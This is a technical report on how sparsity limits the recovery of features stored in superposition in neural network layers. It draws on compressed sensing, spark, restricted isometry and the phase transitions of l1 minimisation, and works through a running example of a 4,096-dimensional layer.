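# Sparsity Thresholds for Recovering Features in Superposition

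## Superposition, sparsity and what it means to recover a feature

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation vector. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the network's input this vector represents, such as whether a passage is in French or mentions a dog. A property is a *feature* if the layer represents it by a direction in the space of activation vectors. A layer is in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so measuring one feature picks up traces of others. The features may still be recoverable if few of them are active on any one input. How few depends on the width of the layer, the number of features and the recovery procedure.

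Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks on synthetic data and found that a layer with two dimensions learned to represent five features once the features were sparse enough. They hoped to explain why many single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so can other arrangements. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the feature directions do not overlap. Superposition therefore has to be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons.

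### The linear model

Write h for the activation vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. Write x for the list of all n feature values, most of them zero on a given input. The model is

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, and W is the d-by-n matrix that has these directions as its columns. W is the *dictionary*. The number of nonzero entries in x is k, and an x with at most k of them is k-sparse. A *decoder* is any procedure that takes h and returns an estimate of x.

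The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that real layers fit this equation. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of the feature values. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports some direct evidence from a vision network. The network's activations for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball added up to something close to its activation for an image of both. Across ten such sets of images, the match was significantly better than a baseline for the activations, but not for the raw pixels. Ten sets is a small sample, and there are exceptions to the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite language model representations of days and months that lie on circles, which a single direction cannot capture. The equation is best treated as an approximation, and its error term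 will matter later, when we consider noise.

The running example will be d = 4,096, n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, taken from Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses 4,096 as a typical width for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The million features and the hundred active ones are assumptions, since nobody has counted the features of a language model.

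A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so with n greater than d some must overlap. A classical result, the Welch bound, gives the least possible size of the worst overlap. Some pair of directions must have an inner product of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) in absolute value, which comes to about 0.016 in the running example. That is tiny. The trouble is that there are so many of them. Taking the inner product of h with wᵢ gives

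⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

and the sum on the right is *interference* from every other active feature. Suppose that the directions are spread as evenly as possible, that every active feature has the value 1 and that the signs of the overlaps are as good as random. If all million features were active, the interference would have a typical size of about 16, against a signal of 1. With a hundred active it is about 0.16.

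Besides limiting interference, sparsity narrows down the possible values of x. The system h = Wx has a million unknowns and 4,096 equations, so the solutions for a given h form a space of at least 995,904 dimensions. Almost all of these solutions have far more than a hundred nonzero entries. If a decoder can assume that the true x is sparse, it can rule these out, which may leave a single candidate.

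### Three directions in a plane

A small example that can be worked by hand has three features in two dimensions. The feature directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2) are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −1/2. The features take only non-negative values. An obvious decoder takes the inner product of h with each direction and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

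If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact whatever t is. Recovery is worse with two features active, as the table shows. The last column gives results for a different decoder, which returns the non-negative code with the smallest sum among those that produce the same h.

| True values x | Activation h | ReLU readout | Smallest-sum code |
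|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two active features are equally strong, the ReLU readout identifies the right pair but halves their values. When one is at least twice as strong as the other, the readout sets the weaker one to zero. The smallest-sum decoder gets both cases right. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged. The code with the smallest sum is therefore the one whose smallest entry is zero, which is the true code whenever at most two features are active.

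When all three features are active at the same strength, h is zero, just as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with colours. If red, green and blue are the three directions, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane. Recovering two active features also depends on features being non-negative. If they could be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would produce the same activation.

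How much a collision matters depends on how often it occurs. Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case, with two on-off features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension and cancel when both are on. If each is on independently with probability p, they cancel with probability p². A ReLU decoder then explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. So a decoder can fail on some 2-sparse input and still be right nearly all the time. A *worst-case* threshold is the largest k at which a decoder succeeds on every k-sparse input, while a *typical-case* threshold requires success only on almost all inputs drawn at random. The two thresholds can differ greatly for the same decoder.

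### Compressed sensing

The mathematics of such thresholds comes mostly from signal processing. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, began with a problem from medical imaging, where software must reconstruct an image from frequency components sampled along a few radial lines. In their test, which used 22 lines, a standard method that set every unsampled component to zero left severe artefacts. They instead searched all the images that agreed with the samples for the one with the least total variation, roughly the one with the fewest and smallest jumps in brightness, and this recovered the original exactly.

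For a sparse list of numbers, the corresponding method is *ℓ1 minimisation*, or basis pursuit, which takes the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the measurements. The smallest-sum decoder in the table is its non-negative version. A direct search for the code with the fewest nonzero entries would have to check exponentially many subsets, whereas ℓ1 minimisation is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Candes and colleagues proved that ℓ1 minimisation recovers a k-sparse signal of length n from d randomly chosen frequencies, with high probability, as long as k is below a constant times d/log n. The constant in their proof is small, but the method did much better in their simulations, succeeding more than 90% of the time when k was at most d/8.

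*Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006), which gave the field its name, extended the result to signals with a few large coefficients and many small ones. About k log n measurements give roughly as accurate a reconstruction as knowing the k largest coefficients in advance. The measurements can be random mixtures chosen without knowing the signal, but the reconstruction has to be nonlinear.

A layer in superposition has the same form, with feature values as the signal and the d entries of h as the measurements. A major difference is that an engineer chooses the measurement matrix and knows it, while training chooses a network's dictionary and nobody knows it. An engineer can also use a slow decoder, but the next layer of a network has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether a network can use features that only an iterative solver can extract.

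### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers mostly use faster decoders than ℓ1 minimisation. A *linear probe* for feature i is a fixed vector bᵢ whose inner product with h estimates xᵢ, sometimes with a bias and a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and found that probes on deeper layers of an image classifier separated the classes better. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, so the researcher has to specify the property beforehand.

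A feature's probe vector does not have to point in the same direction as the feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" that two probes separate perfectly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probes can separate every feature perfectly. They therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The first, linear representation, is that h = Wx. The second, linear accessibility, is the considerably stronger claim that fixed linear probes can also read the features back out.

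A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a bias and sets small or negative results to zero, which leaves a sparse list of numbers. A second matrix turns this list back into an approximation of h. Training favours accurate reconstructions from few active entries, and the columns of the second matrix are the SAE's candidates for the feature directions. The SAE literature calls this matrix the decoder, but here it is called the learned dictionary, because "decoding" in this report means going from h to feature values, which the encoder does.

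The mean number of dictionary entries active per token (a word or piece of a word) is the SAE's *L0*. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 entries with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users. These figures are not measurements of k, because the researcher controls L0 during training. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) where the true k was 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every dictionary entry was corrupted, and with an L0 of 18, many entries were correct but others mixed features together.

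Probes and most SAE encoders are *one-step readouts*, which apply one linear map, then at most a bias and a simple cut-off. *Per-input sparse coding*, such as ℓ1 minimisation, solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. Barin-Pacela and colleagues devised the running example to contrast the two approaches. They estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, so the example's 4,096 dimensions fall between the two. These estimates come from the scaling formulas k log(n/k) and (k²/log k) log(n/k), with the unknown constants set to one. Theorems support the difference in growth, which is linear in k for sparse coding and nearly quadratic for a linear readout. Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for either method depends on the constants, so more careful thresholds are needed to determine that.

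### Four meanings of recovery

The claim that a method has recovered a layer's features can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another.

Recovery may concern the *values*, in which case the decoder returns x itself, exactly or within a stated error. Garg and colleagues require every entry to be within ε of its true value on every k-sparse input. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are trained to minimise average squared error, a weaker standard that allows large errors on rare combinations of features.

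Recovery may instead concern the *support*, the set of active features, whatever their values. The ReLU readout of (1, 1, 0) had the right support but the wrong values. An estimate can also have nearly correct values but the wrong support, for example if it assigns 0.001 to an inactive feature. Exact support recovery is hopeless when active features can be very faint, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict features to the values 0 and 1 in their theorems about it.

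Recovering values or support presupposes a dictionary. Recovering the *directions* means estimating W itself from a large collection of activations, which is what an SAE attempts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses separate tests for recovering directions and recovering activations. A learned dictionary recovers a feature's direction if one of its columns has a large enough inner product with the true direction. It recovers the feature's activations if one of its entries, after thresholding, is active on nearly the same inputs as the true feature. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still fail both tests.

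The final claim is that the network *uses* the feature. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes. Being able to read a feature from the network is weak evidence that the network uses it, because even randomly initialised networks make a wide range of properties linearly readable. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, removing a neuron that detects French text raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

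The next two sections give limits on recovering exact values with a known dictionary, first for an arbitrary decoder and then for ℓ1 minimisation. Recovering the exact values also recovers the support. Probes and single-layer encoders have separate thresholds for approximate values and for support. Noise makes it impossible to recover exact values, so the thresholds in the section on noise mostly concern the support. Thresholds for unknown directions come after that section. Whether the model uses a feature depends on what later layers do with h, so no theorem about decoding h can give a threshold for it. Use comes up again only with coverage claims, which are claims to have found all or a stated share of a model's features.

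## The limit for any decoder: when two inputs give the same activation

If two codes x and x′ satisfy Wx = Wx′, no decoder can tell them apart, as happened with the three directions in the plane. A code is *unrecoverable*, in the strict sense, if another admissible code produces the same activation. Admissible codes are those the decoder cannot rule out in advance, usually all the k-sparse codes and sometimes only those with no negative entries.

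Collisions limit the network too. The later layers of a transformer receive h and the activations for other tokens, so they cannot treat x and x′ differently unless those other activations help distinguish them. Training therefore penalises collisions between common inputs that call for different outputs, but not other collisions.

### Half the width in the worst case

Different k-sparse codes always give different activations exactly when every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. A set of directions is linearly independent if the only way to combine them into the zero vector is to give each a coefficient of zero.

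Suppose two different k-sparse codes x and x′ give the same activation. Their difference z = x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Wz = Wx − Wx′ = 0, so the feature directions for those entries are linearly dependent. Conversely, suppose some 2k directions are linearly dependent. Then Wz = 0 for some nonzero z with at most 2k nonzero entries. Split those entries into two groups of at most k. Let x equal z on the first group and zero elsewhere, and let x′ equal −z on the second group and zero elsewhere. Then x and x′ are different k-sparse codes, and Wx − Wx′ = Wz = 0, so they give the same activation.

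The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the concept to Donoho and Elad (2003). Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2, which is 2,048 in the running example. With probability one, a dictionary of randomly drawn directions has *full spark*, meaning that any d of its columns are independent, so it reaches this limit.

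Above the ceiling, it is easy to construct two inputs that give the same activation. *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (Lai, Li and Mondo, 2016) gives an example with 64 dimensions and 128 features. Any 65 of the feature directions are linearly dependent, and splitting the dependency into groups of 50 and 15 yields a 50-sparse code with the same activation as a 15-sparse one. A decoder that looks for the sparsest code would return the 15-sparse code even when the 50-sparse code is the true one.

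The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, which allows only k = 1, yet two active features were recoverable when no feature could be negative. This exception depends on there being only one more feature than dimensions. Non-negative codes collide when some nonzero z with Wz = 0 has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. For any d + 2 directions, the solutions to Wz = 0 form a space of at least two dimensions, so z can change gradually into −z without passing through zero. Along the way, the numbers of positive and negative entries swap, and at the point where they balance, neither exceeds d/2 + 1. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, some non-negative codes with 2,049 active features therefore collide, and the limit is still 2,048.

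### Almost every code, up to one less than the width

Most codes remain unique even when the number of active features is well above d/2. For example, with three dimensions and two active features, the activations that one pair of features can produce fill a plane through the origin. A different pair fills a different plane, and the two planes meet in a line. Both pairs can produce the activations on that line. Other pairs add more lines to the first plane, but finitely many lines have zero area, so almost every activation on that plane comes from only one pair.

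The same argument works for k active features in d dimensions as long as k is below d. It fails at k = d, because any d independent directions span the whole space, so every set of d features can reproduce every activation. Lai and colleagues proved that, for dictionaries with full spark, any fixed set of fewer than d active features has zero probability of producing a collision if the features' values vary continuously. In their 1,000 simulations with 64 dimensions and 128 features, an iterative variant of ℓ1 minimisation reliably recovered random codes with more than 32 active features.

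*Distributed Compressive Sensing* (Baron, Duarte and colleagues, 2009) gives the number of dimensions needed for a k-sparse code to be unique when the dictionary is random Gaussian. With 2k dimensions, every k-sparse code is unique. For a code chosen independently of the dictionary, k + 1 are enough. With k or fewer, essentially no code is unique. In the running example, the typical-case limit on k is therefore 4,095, about twice the worst-case limit.

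### Repeated and dependent directions

A network's feature directions are not drawn at random, and a few linearly dependent ones can reduce the worst-case threshold to almost zero. If two features have exactly the same direction, the spark is 2 and the threshold is zero, because h depends only on the sum of their values. That sum is still recoverable. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary in the sparse synthesis framework?* (2013) makes a similar point, that when a dictionary's columns are all identical, the signal can be determined even though the code that describes it cannot. An interpretability researcher would naturally count the two features as one and accept that they cannot tell from h which of the two properties is present.

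Suppose instead that the dictionary of the running example is generic except for three directions that add up to zero. The spark is now 3, and the worst-case threshold falls from 2,048 to 1. If features can be negative, then for every code that uses two of the three, another code with no more active features gives the same activation. But a random set of 100 features out of a million includes two of these three with a probability of about 3 in 100 million. The inputs that cause the drop in the threshold therefore almost never occur, at least if features are active independently of each other.

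Related features may well occur together, which makes dependencies between their directions matter more. For example, a model might have features for French news, French recipes, German news and German recipes, where each direction is the sum of a language direction and a genre direction. French news with German recipes then gives exactly the same activation as French recipes with German news. The theorem about almost every code does not help if these features are always 0 or 1, because the collision happens at exactly those values. A dictionary with separate directions for the two languages and the two genres would describe the activation correctly, but it would not recover which language went with which genre, because h does not contain that information.

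### The cost of finding the sparsest code

Even when the true code is the only sparse one, a decoder still has to find it. In the running example, a direct search would have to check up to about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 features. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, as Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) recall in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*. An algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would imply P = NP.

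Some dictionaries can be much easier to handle. In a Vandermonde dictionary, for example, column i consists of the powers 1, tᵢ, tᵢ² and so on of a number tᵢ. It has full spark whenever these numbers are all different, and *On the reconstruction of block-sparse signals with an optimal number of measurements* (2008) notes that an efficient decoder needs only the optimal number of measurements. But with a million different numbers between −1 and 1, neighbours would be two millionths apart on average, so their columns would be almost parallel and the decoder would need h to extremely high precision.

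### Unlimited precision

All the ceilings so far assume that h is exact. Wu and Verdú (2011) found the exact typical-case limit without noise in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*. In their model, each feature's value is drawn independently, from a continuous distribution with probability γ and otherwise from a discrete one, such as one that always gives zero. As n grows with d/n fixed, recovery can succeed with probability approaching one if d/n is above γ, but the probability of error approaches one if d/n is below γ. About γn features have continuous values, so this limit agrees with the ceiling of k just below d.

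Wu and Verdú identify γ with the *information dimension* of a feature, which is the average number of bits of information that each further binary digit adds as the feature's value is recorded more and more precisely. *Lossless Analog Compression* (2018) gives a version for a fixed number of features, with no chance of error. It also gives an exception, a random vector of dimension two that a single linear measurement determines, so the lower limit requires some regularity in how the values are distributed.

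Near the limit, decoding becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in h. Wu and Verdú bound how much their decoder can magnify such a change. With the proportions of the running example, their formula gives a factor of about 37 at k = 100, about 140,000 at k = 2,048 and about 10¹²¹ at k = 4,000. These are upper bounds for one construction, and their absolute size depends on the dictionary's scaling. Wu and Verdú leave open whether a better decoder would avoid such rapid growth. Still, no one should expect to approach the limit of 4,095 in practice.

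On/off features show the role of precision even more clearly. Their values are discrete, so γ is zero and the limit disappears. With a million generic directions in a plane, each of the 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ on/off combinations would give a different activation. But the two coordinates would need a million bits in total, or about 150,000 decimal digits each.

A counting argument gives a more sensible limit. An activation with N distinguishable values can represent at most N codes. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and the decoder can only tell values apart when they differ by at least δ, then Shi and colleagues give the bound

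log₂ N ≤ d log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

If features are either on or off and exactly k are active, there are (n choose k) possible codes, one for each way to pick k features out of n. In the running example, log₂(n choose k) is 1,468 bits, or 0.36 bits for each of the 4,096 coordinates. Recording the strength of each active feature to 8 bits would add 800 bits and raise the total to 0.55 bits per coordinate.

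Storing each coordinate as a 16-bit number gives 65,536 bits, about 45 times the number needed to encode the on/off features. If all those bits were usable, the counting bound would allow about 7,760 active features, looser than the ceiling of 4,095 for continuous values. With one usable bit per coordinate, it would allow 313. The number of usable bits depends mostly on noise, covered in a separate section below.

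The counting bound also helps explain why k log(n/k) appears so often in compressed sensing. When k is much smaller than n, log₂(n choose k) is roughly k log₂(n/k) + 1.44k. If each dimension carries a fixed number of bits, the width must grow at least in proportion to this sum for any decoder.

### Conditions with a margin for error

Spark makes no distinction between directions that are nearly dependent and directions at right angles. The *restricted isometry property* does. A dictionary has this property at order s, with a constant δ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the resolution above), if

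(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every s-sparse x, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so at order 2k the property keeps their activations at least √(1 − δ) times as far apart as the codes themselves. With δ = 0.4 that is 77% of the distance. No two k-sparse codes can then collide, and a small error in h cannot turn one into a distant other. If δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, ℓ1 minimisation also recovers every k-sparse code.

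The restricted isometry property is sufficient but not necessary for ℓ1 minimisation to succeed. The exact condition is the *null space property*, which concerns the vectors z with Wz = 0. Adding such a z to a code leaves h unchanged. It lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the total size of z on the active features, and raises it by the total size of z on the inactive ones. The true code therefore has the smallest sum if the total size of z is always smaller on the active features than on the inactive ones. The null space property of order k requires this for every nonzero z and every set of k features. If it fails for some z and some set, there is a k-sparse code on that set that ℓ1 minimisation does not single out.

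Random dictionaries satisfy both properties with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). Interpretability papers apply the idea to trained networks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use restricted isometry at order 2k as their condition for identifying sparse codes from activations, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on the same condition for exact recovery.

Confirming the condition for a real layer would be hard even if we knew the true dictionary. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the spark, the best restricted isometry constant or the corresponding null space constant is NP-hard. Checking restricted isometry directly in the running example would mean testing about 10⁸²⁵ sets of 200 directions.

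Coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, is easy to compute but gives a much weaker guarantee. If the coherence is μ, any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is independent. Even if the million directions overlapped as little as the Welch bound permits, this would guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 32. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) gives an example showing that a guarantee based on coherence alone cannot be much stronger. The dictionary consists of the coordinate axes and the waves of the discrete Fourier transform. In 4,096 dimensions, no two of its 8,192 directions overlap by more than 1/64, which is about the Welch value for the running example. But the sum of 64 evenly spaced coordinate axes is the same vector as the sum of 64 waves, so two different 64-sparse codes give the same activation.

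Showing that a dictionary lacks the restricted isometry property can be much easier than showing that it has it. Two directions with an inner product of 0.5 force δ to be at least 0.5 at every order from 2 upwards, so one pair 60 degrees apart is enough to void the ℓ1 guarantee above. Such pairs may be common in language models, since we might expect related features to lie close together. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks that arrange correlated features in clusters and cycles, resembling structures that researchers have reported in language models. A guarantee for every sparse code therefore probably won't hold for a trained layer, and results about typical codes are more relevant, provided that the layer's dictionary behaves enough like a random one.

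## The phase transition of ℓ1 minimisation

For a random dictionary, theory precisely predicts the number of active features at which ℓ1 minimisation stops working. Below that number it returns the true code almost every time, and a little above that number it almost never does. The literature calls this abrupt change a *phase transition*.

In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) show the phase transition in an experiment with 100 and then 600 features. They ran 50 trials for each combination of k and d. In each trial, they drew a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries and a k-sparse code, computed h, and tried to recover the code by ℓ1 minimisation. As d increased, the success rate rose from zero to one within a narrow range of d. A curve they had derived from theory almost coincided with the line of 50% success.

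David Donoho and Jared Tanner introduced the usual way to plot the curve, with d/n on the horizontal axis and k/d on the vertical axis. ℓ1 minimisation succeeds below the curve and fails above it. At d/n = 1/2, for example, the curve is at k/d ≈ 0.385, so if a layer has half as many dimensions as features, ℓ1 minimisation can recover the active features as long as they number less than about 38% of the dimensions. The running example is far to the left of that point, at d/n ≈ 0.004 and k/d ≈ 0.024.

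### Counting faces

The codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a solid with flat sides. With three features it is an octahedron, whose corners are at 1 and −1 on each axis. Each face (a corner, edge or triangle) corresponds to a choice of active features and their signs. On the surface, codes with one active feature are at the 6 corners, those with two are on the 12 edges, and those with three are on the 8 triangles.

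A dictionary projects this solid into d dimensions. Rescaling a code x so that its absolute values sum to 1 puts it on one of the solid's faces. If that face stays on the surface after the projection, no code with a smaller sum of absolute values produces the same activation, and ℓ1 minimisation returns x. If the face ends up in the interior, some code with a smaller sum produces that activation, and ℓ1 minimisation returns the wrong answer.

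The three directions in the plane from the first section project the octahedron to a regular hexagon, with corners at the three directions and their negatives. All 6 corners of the octahedron survive, so ℓ1 minimisation recovers every code with one active feature. Only 6 of the 12 edges survive, the ones that join features of opposite sign. ℓ1 minimisation therefore recovers (1, −1, 0) but not (1, 1, 0), which the decoder in the first section could recover only because it ruled out negative values.

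Donoho and Tanner (2009) state in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that, for any fixed dictionary whose columns are in general position, the fraction of k-sparse codes that ℓ1 minimisation recovers equals the fraction of the corresponding faces that survive the projection. A dictionary therefore has a definite success rate at each k, which is the share of all supports and sign patterns that ℓ1 minimisation recovers. Without noise, the strengths of the active features do not affect recovery, so a feature with value 0.001 is no harder to recover than one with value 1.

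For Gaussian dictionaries, Donoho and Tanner proved in earlier papers that the surviving fraction tends to either one or zero as the problem grows while d/n and k/d stay fixed. The curve is the boundary between the two cases. Non-negative features have a separate, higher curve, which comes from projecting a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

### A cone and a random subspace

Amelunxen and colleagues explain the transition in another way, which also leads to a usable formula. Adding a vector z with Wz = 0 to the true code leaves h unchanged. These vectors form the null space of W, which has n − d dimensions. The directions in which a small enough step from the true code does not increase the sum of absolute values form a cone. ℓ1 minimisation succeeds exactly when the cone and the null space share only the zero vector.

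If the cone were a subspace of s dimensions, a random subspace of n − d dimensions would meet it only at zero if the two dimensions added up to at most n, which means s is at most d. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that cones behave in nearly the same way when s is replaced by the cone's *statistical dimension*, the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. For a subspace, this equals the ordinary dimension. ℓ1 minimisation therefore changes from failure to success as d passes the statistical dimension of the cone.

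The closely related null space property in the previous section requires the null space to avoid the cones of all k-sparse codes at once, while the statistical dimension applies to one code at a time.

### The formula

Let e = k/n, let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The transition is at

d/n = min over t ≥ 0 of { e(1 + t²) + (1 − e) · 2[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)] }

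For features known to be non-negative, drop the factor 2.

Both terms come from an upper bound on the statistical dimension. The bound is the average squared distance from a random Gaussian vector g to a set in which the entry for each active feature is t or −t, matching the feature's sign, and the entry for each inactive feature can be anything between −t and t. An active feature therefore contributes the average of (g − t)², which is 1 + t². An inactive feature contributes only when g falls outside the interval, and the average squared excess is 2[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)]. Requiring features to be nonnegative makes the cone smaller. The entry for an inactive feature can then be anything up to t, so only half of the excess remains. Zhang, Liu and Lei (2018), in *Phase Transition of Convex Programs for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that the transition still occurs at a statistical dimension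 when the decoder has constraints like this one.

In the running example e is 0.0001, and the minimum is at t ≈ 3.24. The first term is then 0.001150 and the second is 0.000161, so their sum is 0.001311. Multiplying by a million features gives **about 1,310 dimensions** for 100 active features. Each active feature accounts for about 11.5 dimensions, and the 999,900 inactive ones together account for about 160. If the features are non-negative and the decoder enforces this, about 1,200 dimensions are enough.

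We can also fix the width at 4,096 and solve for k. ℓ1 minimisation then recovers almost all codes with up to **about 370 active features**, or about 420 if the codes are known to be non-negative. The running example has a hundred active features, so on these assumptions it is well inside the recoverable region.

The formula is an upper bound on the statistical dimension, and Amelunxen and colleagues proved that its error is at most 2√(n/k) dimensions. For 100 active features, the error is at most 200 dimensions, which puts the true transition between about 1,110 and 1,310 dimensions. At the threshold for 4,096 dimensions, the error is at most about 100 dimensions, or 11 active features.

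The formula agrees closely with published values of the curve. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives k/d = 0.3848 at d/n = 1/2, and 0.5581 for non-negative features. The formula gives 0.386 and 0.558. Donoho and Tanner used a completely different method, calculating the angles of polytopes.

### Almost every code and every code

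The curve described so far is a typical-case threshold, which Donoho and Tanner call *weak*. Their *strong* threshold covers the worst case. Below it, a random dictionary very probably loses no faces, while above it the expected number of lost faces grows without limit. Even a huge number of lost faces can be a tiny share of the total, so the two thresholds can be far apart. At d/n = 1/2, the strong threshold is k/d = 0.0894, less than a quarter of the weak one.

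For layers with many more features than dimensions, the 2005 paper gives simple approximations. The weak threshold requires

d ≈ 2k log(n/d)

and the strong one requires

d ≈ 2e k log(n/(d√π))

where this e is the constant 2.718… and the logarithms are natural. With 100 active features, the first approximation gives 1,325 dimensions, within about 1% of the full formula. The second gives about 2,870. At a width of 4,096, it allows about 150 active features. Donoho and Tanner note that this approximation is slightly optimistic and becomes accurate only slowly, so the true worst-case figure is somewhat below 150.

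The table compares these thresholds with the previous section's limits for an arbitrary decoder. All the values assume no noise and a random dictionary known to the decoder.

| Decoder and standard | Width needed for 100 active features | Active features allowed at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Any decoder, almost every code | 101 | 4,095 |
| Any decoder, every code | 200 | 2,048 |
| ℓ1, almost every code, non-negative features | about 1,200 | about 420 |
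| ℓ1, almost every code, either sign | about 1,310 | about 370 |
| ℓ1, every code, either sign | at least 2,870 | at most 150 |

At this width, ℓ1 minimisation handles less than a tenth of the active features that an ideal decoder could in principle. But the ideal decoder would need an enormous search and impossibly precise activations.

The worst-case guarantees from the restricted isometry property are even weaker. Maleki and Donoho (2009) point out in *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* that these guarantees cover some region of the plane, but ℓ1 minimisation actually succeeds in a much larger region.

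### Why k log(n/k) is not a threshold

Many papers summarise compressed sensing by saying that d must be at least C k log(n/k) for some constant C. This gives no threshold unless C is known. Jørgensen and Sidky (2018), in *How little data is enough?*, state the condition in this form, with C unspecified, and then use phase diagrams to find how much data a scanner needs.

Setting C to one gives Barin-Pacela and colleagues' estimate of about 920 dimensions for the running example, which is below the range allowed by Amelunxen and colleagues' error bound. With 920 dimensions, the full formula gives a limit of only about 67 active features, so ℓ1 minimisation would almost always fail to recover a hundred. The formula with C = 1 also overestimates how many active features are recoverable at a given width, and this error matters more for interpretability. At a width of 4,096, it gives about 545,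 nearly 50% more than the true figure of about 370.

No single constant makes the growth formula accurate at every level of sparsity. At the transition, d divided by k log(n/k) is about 1.42 for 100 active features out of a million, and about 1.58 when d is half of n. The ratio tends to 2 as features become extremely sparse, but so slowly that 2 is a poor choice for any realistic layer. A computer can do the minimisation over t almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the growth formula when the full one applies.

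### How wide the transition is

At finite size, there is a band in which ℓ1 minimisation sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The general theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues bounds the width of this band for every convex decoder and every kind of structure, but the bound is loose for very sparse codes. For 99% confidence with a million features, it requires a margin of about 6,900 dimensions on either side of the transition, which is more than the layer has.

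*Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (Goldstein, Nourdin and Peccati, 2014) sharpens this picture by showing that, under fairly mild conditions, the success probability rises with d roughly like the cumulative curve of a normal distribution whose variance is at most twice the statistical dimension. For 100 active features, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 51 dimensions, and success should go from rare to almost certain over roughly 200 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, one standard deviation corresponds to about ten active features, so layers with 300 and 450 active features would be safely below and above the threshold, respectively.

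Donoho and Tanner's simulations in the 2009 paper agree with this. With 1,600 features and 640 dimensions, the standard deviation of the transition was again about ten active features. With 1,600 features, the observed 50% point differed from the theoretical curve by less than two active features at every width they report, and the difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n.

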